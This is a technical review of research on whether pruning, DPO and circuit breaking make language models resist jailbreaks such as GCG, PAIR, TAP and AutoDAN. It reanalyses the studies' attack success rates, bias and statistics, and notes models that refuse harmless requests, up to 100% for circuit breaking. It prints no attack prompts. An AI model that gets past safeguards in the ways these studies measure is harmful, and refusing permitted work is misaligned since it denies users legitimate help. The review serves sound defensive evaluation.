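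Llama-2 Chat was the most resistant model before pruning and gained the most from it. Its refusals rose by an average of 8.5% across the five categories, and its resistance was highest at 20% sparsity. At 30% it was less resistant than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately. Mistral, which refused nothing in some categories, hardly changed. Misinformation was Llama-2 Chat's weakest category, with an unusually high jailbreak rate at every sparsity. Hasan and colleagues present the category results as bar charts without a table of counts, so readers cannot run a paired test on any one category.

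It is unclear from the wording whether 8.5% means percentage points or a relative increase. If it means points, the gain is probably real for these ten templates. If we count each of the 225 requests only once, which is the cautious way to treat clustered data, a gain of 8.5 points would be statistically significant unless the pruned and unpruned models gave different results on more than about 40% of the requests.

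It is much less certain that the gain extends to other jailbreaks, because the prompts come from only ten templates, each supplying a tenth of them. An average gain of 8.5 points could come from a single template, if the model went from refusing none of its prompts to refusing 85% of them. Hasan and colleagues also tried pruning the attention layers, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, and all layers together, and reported the gain for the setting that worked best, which was pruning only the attention layers at 20%. If they chose this setting using the same prompts on which they measured the gain, it would probably do somewhat worse on new prompts.

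The benchmark scores are evidence against the idea that the pruned model refused more because it understood less. At 20% sparsity, Llama-2 Chat's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 48.3% to 47.5%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 19.7% to 18.2%. Its ability to find numbers in long documents was almost unchanged. However, none of these benchmarks measures over-refusal. Llama-2 was already prone to over-refusal before pruning, and some of the additional refusals could reflect the same general reluctance.

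Hasan and colleagues conclude that pruning strengthens whatever safety training a model already has. This is a guess based on only three models, and their own measurements suggest that Mistral's refusals may have stayed the same because pruning barely changed the model. Perplexity measures how improbable ordinary text is under a model, and lower is better. Pruning the attention layers to 30% raised Llama-2 Chat's perplexity from 6.943 to 7.259, but Mistral's only from 5.938 to 5.944. The idea that pruning strengthens existing safety training gets some indirect support from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), in which pruning aimed specifically at harmful responses raised refusals in aligned models and lowered them in models without alignment training.

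### The tests with GCG and AdvBench

Hasan and colleagues also ran GCG, an attack that appends a machine-found string of characters, on ten requests. It succeeded on four against the unpruned model, and on five, four, none and four against versions pruned to four sparsity levels. They report the fall from four to none as significant (p = 0.03).

An exact test does not support this. With 20 attacks and four successes in total, the chance that all four successes land on the unpruned model is 210/4,845, or 4.3%. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this, so Fisher's two-sided test gives p = 0.087. If the ten requests were the same for both versions, the right test is McNemar's, and four differences that all favour the pruned model give p = 0.125. (The reported 0.03 is close to the 0.025 that comes from a large-sample approximation, which is unreliable for ten requests.)

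There were also four pruned versions to choose from, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0125, and even the reported p-value is higher than that. A rough test of whether all five versions share the same success rate gives p ≈ 0.15. Pruning may still have helped against GCG at that one sparsity, but ten requests were too few to show it.

The AdvBench test is much larger, but the model refused almost all of its 5,720 prompts even before pruning. AdvBench contains 520 requests, so ten templates would make only 5,200 prompts. The reported total fits eleven prompts per request, perhaps the ten templates plus the plain request. After pruning, refusals rose from 5,699 to 5,706, so failures fell from 21 (0.37%) to 14 (0.24%). Even if all 5,720 responses were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

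The test began with only 21 failures, which left almost no room for improvement. Jailbreaks rarely succeeded with AdvBench's requests, which are mostly blatant, but often succeeded with the authors' own, which include low-severity ones. The gain in the main test may therefore have come largely from borderline requests, where a small shift in the model's caution changes more answers.

### Sharper attention and regularisation

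Hasan and colleagues attribute their result to regularisation, which makes a model fit the peculiarities of its training data less closely so that it performs better on unfamiliar input, such as a jailbreak template. They think pruning helps the model recognise the harmful request despite the template around it, and they offer four pieces of evidence.

When a language model processes a token, it divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones. On the jailbreak prompts, pruned models concentrated their attention on fewer tokens. This effect levelled off at 20% sparsity, but resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply between 20% and 30%, so sharper attention cannot fully explain how pruning affects resistance.

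They then measured attention with an "IgnoreJailbreak" score, which is the share of attention from tokens in the harmful request that goes to other tokens in the request instead of to the template. A higher score means that the template distracts the model less. The score peaked at 20% sparsity, as resistance did. This matches the theory better, but the comparison covers only a few sparsity levels and doesn't show that the change in attention caused the refusals.

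As a third piece of evidence, Hasan and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two versions of Llama-2 assigned to the jailbreak prompts. When both versions assigned about the same probability to a plain request, the version at 20% sparsity assigned a lower probability than the other to the same request inside a template. Hasan and colleagues take this as a sign that the pruned model is more sensitive to unnatural text. But a model can assign a low probability to a prompt without refusing it, and they did not test whether the prompts whose probability fell most were the ones that the pruned model newly refused.

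The paper's last experiment uses linear regression, a far simpler kind of model. It covers 12 simulated settings with 60 trials each. Each trial fitted a regression with correlated inputs, removed the 30% of weights with the lowest WANDA scores and measured the error on new data. Pruning reduced the error significantly in nine settings, but by at most about 2%, as in a fall from 1.48 to 1.45, and in one setting the error rose. This shows that WANDA can act as a regulariser in principle, but it is weak evidence about refusals, because a regression has no safety training that pruning could strengthen or destroy.

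### Refusals after pruning for compression

Chhabra and Khalili (2025) ran the closest later test in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using the same Llama-2 model and pruning method but at 50% sparsity. They gave the model 100 AdvBench requests, both plain and with adversarial suffixes they had computed beforehand. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals.

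| Version of Llama-2 Chat | ASR, plain requests | ASR, with suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 16% | 9% |
| WANDA, calibrated on harmful requests and refusals | 17% | 13% |
| WANDA, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% |
| Magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% |

The rise from 9% to 24% is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01 even in an unpaired test), but the rise to 13% could easily be chance. Llama-3 showed the same pattern. Its ASR under suffixes rose from 1% to 4% with the safety-related calibration text, and to 13% with the ordinary text. WANDA keeps the weights whose inputs are large on the calibration text, so weights that matter mainly for refusals are more likely to survive if that text contains refusals. The calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench, so the results may overstate the benefit of safety-related calibration text.

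Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to a change in the "refusal direction". Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a model's internal activations largely controls whether the model refuses a request. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. In the pruned Llama-2 models, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.54 with the original (1 would mean the same direction). Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely instead of removing them, left the direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.996.

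The details fit this explanation less well. Of the two WANDA versions of Llama-2, the safer one had a direction less similar to the original (0.35, against 0.54 for the other). The same was true of Llama-3 (0.73 against 0.90). A changed direction may mean that pruning has disturbed the refusal mechanism, but the size of the change does not predict how much safety the model loses.

Results on more recent models are mixed. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) includes tests of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with no changes other than pruning. Jailbreaks succeeded 7.7% of the time before pruning and 9.3% after WANDA at 20% sparsity. With SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones, the rate was 9.0% at 20% sparsity, 17.3% at 50% and 25.0% in the 2:4 pattern. The published percentages are all consistent with 300 responses per version. If that was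 the sample size, chance could easily explain the increases at 20% sparsity, but not the larger ones.

Magnitude pruning at 50% gave the lowest jailbreak rate, 5.7%, but it also cut the model's average benchmark score from 71.2% to 24.6% and left it unable to solve any of the programming or mathematics problems. Ranking models by jailbreak rate alone would therefore make this broken model look the safest.

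Von Rad and colleagues measured safety with a composite score for resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests and avoidance of over-refusal, expressed as a percentage of the unpruned model's score. With WANDA at 50% sparsity, Llama-3.1-8B scored 100.7 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.7. Yet Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, while Qwen's fell only from 86.7% to 75.8%. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, there was almost no rank correlation (−0.04) between retained ability and retained safety. These safety scores warrant caution because opposite changes in the components can cancel out, and because the judge agreed with human labels on only 61.5% of the jailbreak responses that von Rad and colleagues checked.

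Few of these tests cover the range in which Hasan and colleagues saw a benefit. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers part of it, testing magnitude pruning at 10% and 20% on six models with 100 harmful requests and no jailbreak template. After pruning, the models stopped refusing between 0% and 14% of the requests, which Li and colleagues describe as severe destabilisation of safety alignment.

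Their own table suggests something milder. It also gives the share of requests whose outcome changed in either direction, and that share is much larger than the share that lost a refusal. If both are percentages of the same 100 requests, the difference between them is the number that gained a refusal:

| Model | Lost / gained at 10% sparsity | Lost / gained at 20% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
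| Gemma-2-2B | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |
| **Total** | **28 / 35** | **44 / 40** |

None of the twelve comparisons is significant on McNemar's test. Pruning changed which requests the models refused, but there is no sign that it changed how many, so the result is close to neutral for overall safety. A lost refusal still matters to someone who relies on it. The result is also less certain because the judge counted any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, including answers that gave a warning and then complied.

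Structured pruning removes whole channels or other units instead of scattered weights. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, used a version that updates the choice of what to remove as prompts arrive. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2 Chat refused 32% of the time with random pruning, 38% with a standard method, and 57% with their own method, which protects channels that are active on harmful prompts. The choice of what to remove clearly matters here. But Patel and colleagues assigned the unpruned model a perfect score in their accuracy comparison instead of measuring it, so that comparison can't show how much accuracy the model lost through pruning. Some figures also differ between their text and table, including the standard method's accuracy at this ratio, which is 57.5% in one and 62.4% in the other.

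### Bias after pruning

A model can keep refusing harmful requests and still become more prejudiced in its ordinary answers. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested this in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* with 12,148 questions from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. They used only questions that don't give enough information to answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". They pruned three models at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity and asked each question five times. A model that guessed at random would give the stereotyped answer a third of the time.

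| Model | Stereotyped answers, unpruned | WANDA at 50% | WANDA at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

Mistral at 50% sparsity is the most worrying case. Its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, so it would have passed a routine check, yet it gave the stereotyped answer more than half the time. That is well above chance, so the model was not just guessing. Gemma's rate of 33.2% at 70% sparsity, however, is what random guessing would produce. It is hard to call this amplified bias, although a model that guesses at someone's guilt or competence can still do harm.

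Rath and Maliakkal argue for a "Smart Pruning Paradox", in which WANDA is the most dangerous method because it preserves fluent language while making the model less cautious. They suggest that WANDA discards weights that matter little on ordinary text but help the model recognise when it lacks information. This explanation fits the results for Mistral at 50% sparsity but not those for Phi at the same sparsity, where magnitude pruning produced stereotyped answers 32% to 35% of the time in every bias category, compared with 9% to 22% for WANDA. Neither method made much difference for Gemma.

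WANDA had little effect at low sparsity. Rath and Maliakkal examined questions where the unpruned model had never given the stereotyped answer in five tries. The pruned models gave it at least once on 0.2% to 1.1% of these questions after 10% pruning, and on 0.3% to 6.7% after 30% pruning. Some of these changes would have happened without pruning, since the models' answers vary randomly between runs.

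Von Rad and colleagues also used BBQ and again found that the effect depends on the model. After WANDA pruning at 50% sparsity, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 50.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 83.1% to 79.4%. Llama's MMLU score also fell by about a third, so poorer comprehension probably explains some of its decline on BBQ.

### What could reconcile the results

The amount of pruning explains a good part of the disagreement. Attention layers hold about a third of Llama-2 7B's weights, so pruning them to 20% sparsity removes only about 6% of the whole model. Pruning all linear layers to 50%, as compression studies usually do, removes roughly eight times as much. Hasan and colleagues found that safety fell below its starting point at 30% sparsity, so the harm that others found at 50% doesn't contradict them, though it does show how narrow the useful range would be. Perplexity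 is a poor guide to where that range ends. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) reported that pruned models could lose ability at 25% to 30% sparsity while their perplexity barely changed.

At 10% to 20% sparsity, the evidence from other models is close to neutral:

| Study | Pruning at 20% sparsity | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | WANDA, attention layers only | 225 requests in ten templates | Llama-2 Chat refuses more, Mistral about the same |
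| *Fewer Weights, More Problems* | WANDA | Jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B | ASR 7.7% → 9.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Magnitude, linear layers | 100 plain requests, six models | 44 refusals lost, 40 gained |

Differences in the layers pruned and the pruning method could also explain this. In Hasan and colleagues' comparison, pruning the MLP layers or all layers protected Llama-2 Chat less than pruning only the attention layers. Magnitude pruning ignores the model's inputs, and at 50% sparsity it damaged Llama-2's refusals far more than WANDA did. Li and colleagues' results are therefore only weak evidence about attention-only WANDA.

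The test set also matters because, if pruning works by making a template less distracting, it should help against templates but not against plain requests. Li and colleagues used only plain requests, so their neutral result is consistent with Hasan and colleagues' theory. Suffix attacks fit the theory less well. They also add distracting text to a request, yet Chhabra and Khalili found them more successful after pruning, although at a sparsity where Hasan and colleagues would expect pruning to do harm.

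The choice of model may matter most. Llama-2 Chat, which dates from 2023, had unusually cautious safety training and is the only model for which any of these studies reports a clear gain. None of the later studies repeats the original experiment with attention-only WANDA at 20% and new templates, either on Llama-2 Chat or on a newer model. Such a test would need many more than ten templates. It should also include a control with the same share of attention weights removed at random, to find out whether WANDA's choice of weights contributes to the effect, and a set of harmless requests to check for over-refusal.

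## Alignment tuning, and its direct comparison with pruning

Alignment tuning adjusts a model's weights, whereas pruning deletes some of them. Most developers tune their chat models before release, and a team that wants to harden an open model can then prune it, tune it further, or do both. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pruning, circuit breaking and DPO, a form of alignment tuning, on the same tests. Pruning left far fewer harmful answers than DPO did, though the version of DPO tested was probably weak. Pruning also doubled the model's refusal rate on harmless requests.

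### How DPO works

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a simpler alternative to RLHF. Each training example consists of a request x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. In safety training, x might be a request for a private person's address, y_w a refusal, and y_l an answer that gives the address.

RLHF looks for a model that earns a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model before training. For the ideal solution π* to that problem, the reward of any answer y can be written in terms of probabilities:

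r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to request x, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Z(x) depends on the request but not the answer. The ratio of the two models' probabilities therefore replaces RLHF's separate reward model.

The next ingredient is a standard model of human choice (Bradley-Terry), in which the chance that a person prefers y_w to y_l is σ(r_w − r_l). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Both answers belong to the same request, so Z(x) cancels in the subtraction. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that chance, averaged over all the triples:

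L = −log σ( β × { log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] } )

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the refusal ten times as probable and the harmful answer a tenth as probable, then with β = 0.1 the number inside σ is 0.1 × ln(100) = 0.46, and the loss falls to 0.489. If the refusal becomes a thousand times as probable and the harmful answer a thousandth as probable, the loss falls to 0.224. Each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ, which falls from 0.5 to 0.39 and then to 0.20 in this example. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model hasn't learned yet.

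The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. A model can therefore reduce it by making the harmful answer much less probable without making the refusal any more probable, and the probability may go to some third answer instead. Also, if every preferred answer in the data is a refusal, only the pull towards the reference model discourages the model from refusing harmless requests.

### How circuit breaking works

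Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, targets the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. Training pushes these activations away from the original model's on harmful text and keeps them close to the original's on harmless text. A model that begins a harmful answer should then produce nonsense.

This defence is attractive because it doesn't need to detect the attack. A role-play and an encoded request both have to produce harmful text to succeed, and the method intervenes at that point. But nonsense output makes the results harder to score, because it is neither a harmful answer nor a proper refusal.

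### What DPO achieves against jailbreaks

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, tested how much DPO could add to models their developers had already tuned. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

They collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and sorted them by hand into 27 topics. Wrapping the requests in 20 attack styles gave them 61,830 prompts, including the plain versions. They grouped the 27 topics into nine broader ones, then left three of these and nine attack styles out of DPO training and used them for the main test.

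Each model answered the training prompts, and its unsafe answers became the rejected answers in its training pairs. The preferred answers came from two other models, which were instructed to be safe when answering the plain requests. This produced 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model.

Training each model on all its pairs lowered its ASR by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving at a steady rate. Model family mattered more than size. Larger models had been safer before the extra training, but after 1,000 pairs the small Llama was safer than the large Qwen. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

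Over-refusal stayed roughly level in three of the four models. In the large Llama, which was the safest, refusals of harmless requests on OR-Bench rose above 20% at close to 4,000 pairs. Its written answers also changed so much that its score on an open-ended knowledge test dropped sharply, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. In an extra experiment with 50,000 training examples, the small Llama refused up to 35% of OR-Bench's main set and 70% of its hard set. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing harmless examples into the training data because every mixture they tried left the model less safe. However, they judged the mixtures by ASR alone, even though harmless examples are an obvious way to limit over-refusal.

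ASR varied little between harm topics and much more between attack styles. The hardest styles also differed from model to model, even within a family. This suggests that a DPO-tuned model's score depends more on which attacks a team chooses than on which harms it asks about.

The design exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues deliberately put the two attack styles that had drawn the most unsafe answers into the test set, alongside seven variants of a single family, which guarantees a wide spread. The test set covered only three topics: illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health. Discrimination and violence were both training topics, and personal information was a small part of non-violent crimes, so we can't assume that the small variation between topics holds for those harms.

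### How "Pruning Unsafe Tickets" chooses weights

Si and colleagues propose that a tuned model still contains small subnetworks, left over from its original training, that produce harmful answers. They call these "unsafe tickets" and try to remove them.

They first put harmful prompts to the model and use Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, to sort its answers into safe and unsafe. From each group they pick 32 varied examples, cut to 50 tokens. They then score every weight twice with a modified version of WANDA, once on the unsafe answers and once on the safe ones. The modification is that the size of a weight's input counts only while the model is writing its answer, not while it is reading the prompt. The final score is a ratio:

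I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A weight of 0.5 whose input has size 6 during unsafe answers and 2 during safe ones scores 3.0 and 1.0, so its ratio is 3. A weight of 0.1 on the same input scores 0.6 and 0.2, so its ratio is also 3.

The weight's size appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it nearly cancels. The ratio is therefore high mainly for inputs that are more active during unsafe answers than during safe ones, and the method cuts the connections that carry them. This is almost the reverse of ordinary WANDA, which removes the connections that contribute least.

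The cutting happens in stages. The program scores each component of the model (one weight matrix in one layer), removes 10% of the weights from the component with the highest score, recalculates, and repeats until about 3% of all weights are gone. This is the greedy version. The beam-search version keeps five partly pruned models at each stage, tries several next cuts on each, and keeps the five candidates that best combine a low loss on safe answers with a high loss on unsafe ones. (The published formula subtracts the unsafe loss from the safe one and keeps the highest result, which would select the wrong candidates, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

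### The results on Mistral-7B

The main test used Mistral-7B Instruct v0.2, which hardly changed when Hasan and colleagues pruned it with ordinary WANDA. Si and colleagues measured unsafe answers on HarmBench's plain requests, over-refusal on JailbreakBench's harmless ones, and general usefulness on MT-Bench, in which a model rates answers out of ten.

| Version | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Usefulness |
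|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruning, all components equally | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Pruning, greedy | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Pruning, beam search | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Pruning every component equally ruined the model, so the choice of where to prune matters. Beam search has not been shown to be safer than the greedy version, since the half-point gap between them amounts to three responses.

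Si and colleagues' figures suggest that much of the effect is a broader tendency to refuse, although they describe it as removing unsafe behaviour while preserving the model's abilities. On HarmBench, refusals rose by 37.5 points, from 55.7% to 93.2%, while unsafe answers fell by only 21.7 points. If both figures come from the same responses, about 16 points of the new refusals replaced answers that had not counted as unsafe. Over-refusal on harmless requests also doubled, which is consistent with a broader tendency to refuse.

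None of the figures in the table involves a jailbreak. Si and colleagues ran four jailbreak attacks separately, and left DPO out:

| Version | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 53.2% | 45.7% | 54.0% | 51.2% |
| Circuit breaking | 14.0% | 0% | 55.7% | 6.7% |
| Safety instruction | 0% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| Pruning, beam search | 17.5% | 0.7% | 21.8% | 13.5% |

The pruned model's average ASR was 13.4%, against 51.0% for the untreated model. This is a large improvement, but the pruned model is still far more exposed than its 1.17% on plain requests suggests. Si and colleagues describe the attacks as targeting the untreated Mistral-7B, so they may have reused prompts fitted to that model on the other versions. If so, the figures for those versions are lower bounds.

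They conclude from the PAIR result that circuit breaking generalises poorly to attacks written in coherent language. But TAP works much like PAIR, with a language model rewriting the request until it succeeds. Circuit breaking cut TAP's success rate to 6.7%, so coherent language can't explain both results. The PAIR figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### How the ranking depends on over-refusal

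To rank the four main versions, a team has to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is. Let λ be the weight of one percentage point of over-refusal relative to one point of unsafe answers. A defence's score is then its unsafe rate plus λ times its over-refusal rate, and the lowest score is best.

| Version | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 23.0 | 25.1 | 45.5 | 249.8 |
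| DPO | 17.2 | 19.4 | 40.7 | 254.0 |
| Circuit breaking | 1.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Pruning, beam search | 1.6 | 5.8 | 47.2 | 461.2 |
| **Best** | Circuit breaking | Pruning | DPO | Untreated |

Each of the four comes first in one column. Circuit breaking is best when λ is below about 0.02, pruning between 0.02 and 0.71, DPO between 0.71 and 5.8, and the untreated model above that. The 5.8 threshold is very uncertain because DPO and the untreated model differ by only one point of over-refusal. The safety instruction beats circuit breaking at any λ above zero and beats pruning when λ is below about 0.09, though it adds 775 tokens to every request.

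λ depends on who uses the model as well as on how harmful the answers are. If a service receives nine harmless but suspicious-looking requests for every harmful one, and its operator considers a harmful answer ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, then λ is 9/10 and DPO does better than pruning. For a service with mostly hostile users, pruning would do better on the same table.

JailbreakBench's harmless requests resemble harmful ones by design, so a 46% refusal rate there doesn't mean that ordinary users would have nearly half their requests refused. The usefulness scores are a better guide to everyday use, and tuning does better on them than pruning. DPO lowered the score by 0.12 points out of ten and pruning lowered it by 0.94, which is hard to reconcile with Si and colleagues' description of the loss as minimal. The circuit-breaking model scored slightly higher than the untreated one,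 even though it failed on all of JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

Pruning's trade-off looks better on larger models. On the 12-billion-weight Mistral-Nemo, beam search cut unsafe answers from 24.2% to 4.33%, while over-refusal rose only from 17.7% to 25.3%. Pruning is preferable to leaving that model untreated for any λ up to about 2.6, compared with 0.93 for Mistral-7B. The change in over-refusal is hard to predict. Over-refusal rose from 42.5% to 65.0% in Google's Gemma-7B but fell from 43.0% to 24.3% in a version of Llama 3. Preference training makes a model safer only if the preferences reward safety. Another team had trained that Llama with SimPO, a variant of DPO, and Si and colleagues say this training had broken its safety alignment.

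### Whether the baselines got the same care

Si and colleagues ran DPO training once, for a single pass with fixed settings, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of human preferences built for safety training. The resulting model barely differs from the untreated one. The reduction from 22.8% to 17.0% has a p-value of about 0.08 in an unpaired test that allows for repeated sampling of the same requests. A paired test would probably give a lower p-value, but the evidence that this DPO run had any effect is modest.

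Pruning had advantages over DPO in this comparison. Si and colleagues argue that public safety datasets often don't match a particular model's failures, so they built the pruning data from Mistral's own unsafe answers. They didn't use such data for DPO, although Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues showed that DPO can use them. Si and colleagues also chose the final pruned model by its safety and usefulness on separate data, but describe no similar selection for DPO.

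Si and colleagues also tried several pruning settings. Removing 1%, 10%, 15% or 20% of a component's weights at each step gave unsafe rates of 7.50%, 1.67%, 3.83% and 5.00%. Each rate corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 600, as the main results do, and the 1.67% matches the greedy version's main result. They therefore most likely compared settings on the same HarmBench requests they used for the final test. That would make the chosen setting look better than it is, but it can't explain the whole gap between pruning and DPO, because even the worst pruning setting did much better than their DPO run.

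For Mistral-7B and an image-reading model built on it, Si and colleagues used circuit-breaking versions released by the method's developers. Both gave almost no unsafe answers but had 100% over-refusal. On the two larger Mistral models, circuit breaking didn't lower the unsafe rates, which were 24.3% and 17.2%, compared with 24.2% and 15.8% untreated. Si and colleagues give no training settings for those two models. A failed training run seems more likely than a method that prevents almost all unsafe answers at one size and has no effect at the next.

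The 100% refusal rate also partly reflects how responses were scored. The circuit-breaking model's answers to harmless requests got an average quality rating of 2.83 out of ten, and Si and colleagues mention that its outputs included random text. Many of the "refusals" may therefore have been nonsense, which is no better for the user but is a different fault from excessive caution.

More pruning, more training pairs or stronger circuit breaking will usually reduce unsafe answers but increase refusals, so comparing the three methods at one setting each shows little about which has the better trade-off. A fairer test would adjust each method until all three refused the same share of harmless requests, say 25%, and then compare unsafe answers and ASRs. It would also train DPO on the model's own failures and run new jailbreak searches on each version.

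### The category counts

On HarmBench, unsafe responses fell from 137, spread over six harm categories, to seven, all in misinformation. Si and colleagues do not state the total number of responses, but their rates imply 600. They sampled three answers per request, and HarmBench's standard set, which Luo and Han also used, has 200 requests. With that total, 137 and seven unsafe responses give the reported rates of 22.8% and 1.17%, and the DPO rate corresponds to 102 unsafe responses.

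The published confidence interval for the untreated model, 18.0% to 27.8%, supports this reading. A textbook interval would run from 19.5% to 26.2% with 600 independent responses, and from 17.0% to 28.6% with 200. The published width corresponds to about 280 independent responses. By the design-effect formula, the three answers to each request were correlated at about 0.56, so the second and third samples together added less than half as much information as the first.

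Five categories ended with no unsafe responses, which Si and colleagues call complete elimination. They do not give the number of requests in each category. If the 200 were spread evenly, each category would have about 33, and zero successes in 33 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 10.6%. A category with 20 requests would have a limit of 16.8%. (Counting all three samples as independent would wrongly lower the limit for an average category to 3.6%.)

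A count of zero unsafe responses can still be good evidence that a category improved. If the untreated model gave at least 16 unsafe responses in a category, they came from at least six different requests, because each request has only three samples. Six requests that all change in the same direction are just enough for significance (p = 0.03). The average category had 23 unsafe responses before pruning, so several categories probably meet this standard, but readers can't tell which ones without each category's starting count.

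The concentration of failures in misinformation may be real, since misinformation was also the weakest category for Llama-2 Chat in Hasan and colleagues' pruning experiment. But the seven responses could come from as few as three requests. If three failures fell at random into six equal categories, all three would land in the same category about 3% of the time. Llama Guard's list of 14 harms covers elections and defamation but has no general category for misinformation, so the judge could also have missed some cases.

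On a second set, CatHarmfulQA, unsafe responses fell from 188 to nine across 11 categories. Two remained in each of malware, fraud and privacy violation, and one in each of illegal activity, child abuse and adult content. The other five categories had none, which is about what chance alone would produce. If nine responses fell at random into 11 equal categories, about 4.7 categories would be empty on average, so the zeros are not evidence that pruning works better for those five.

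All these counts compare the pruned model with the untreated one. Si and colleagues give no category counts for DPO or circuit breaking, so their study can't show whether pruning or tuning works better for any particular harm.

### Other comparisons on a shared set of prompts

Three other recent studies compare many more defences. The broadest, *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), tested 29 defences against 19 attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B.

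| Study | Defences | Prompts | Results by harm category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Pruning, DPO, circuit breaking, safety instruction | 200 requests, three samples each | Pruned and untreated models only |
| Chen and colleagues | 29, including five that change the weights | 342 requests in 12 categories | For models, not for defences |
| Luo and Han | 15, all outside the model | 100 requests, then 200 others | Main results pool all harms |
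| Pratap and colleagues | Six, all outside the model | 100 public jailbreak prompts | Main findings concern models and defences |

Chen and colleagues include five defences that change the weights, though neither plain DPO nor pruning. Without a defence, the average ASR over the 19 attacks was 51%. Averaging the published figures for each defence gives these results:

| Defence | How it changes the model | Average ASR |
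|---|---|---|
| Backdoor Alignment | Trains a hidden trigger for safe behaviour | 16% |
| C-AdvIPO | Trains against simulated attacks | 25% |
| Safety-Tuned LLaMAs | Adds safety examples to fine-tuning | 25% |
| DELMAN | Edits selected weights | 31% |
| Layer-AdvPatcher | Edits selected layers | 38% |

The two methods that edit the weights directly did worst of the five, and Layer-AdvPatcher had the highest average of all 29 defences. This is only a hint in favour of training over editing, because neither editing method is pruning and the tables don't show over-refusal. The two best defences overall did not change the weights. RA-LLM, which deletes random parts of the prompt and checks what remains, averaged 13%. ICD, which adds examples of safe answers to the prompt, averaged 15%.

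The averages hide wide differences between attacks, much as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found for DPO. Rephrasing a request in the past tense succeeded 54% of the time without a defence and between 35% and 54% of the time with each of the 29 defences. Under PAIR, the range across defences was 1% to 63%.

Chen and colleagues' 12 categories include insults and discrimination, violence and terrorism, information theft, and harm to minors. They based the categories on Chinese regulations and international standards, and let the sizes vary because they put the quality of each request first. They say that every category has enough samples for a meaningful evaluation, but an average of 28.5 requests per category is enough to detect only very large differences.

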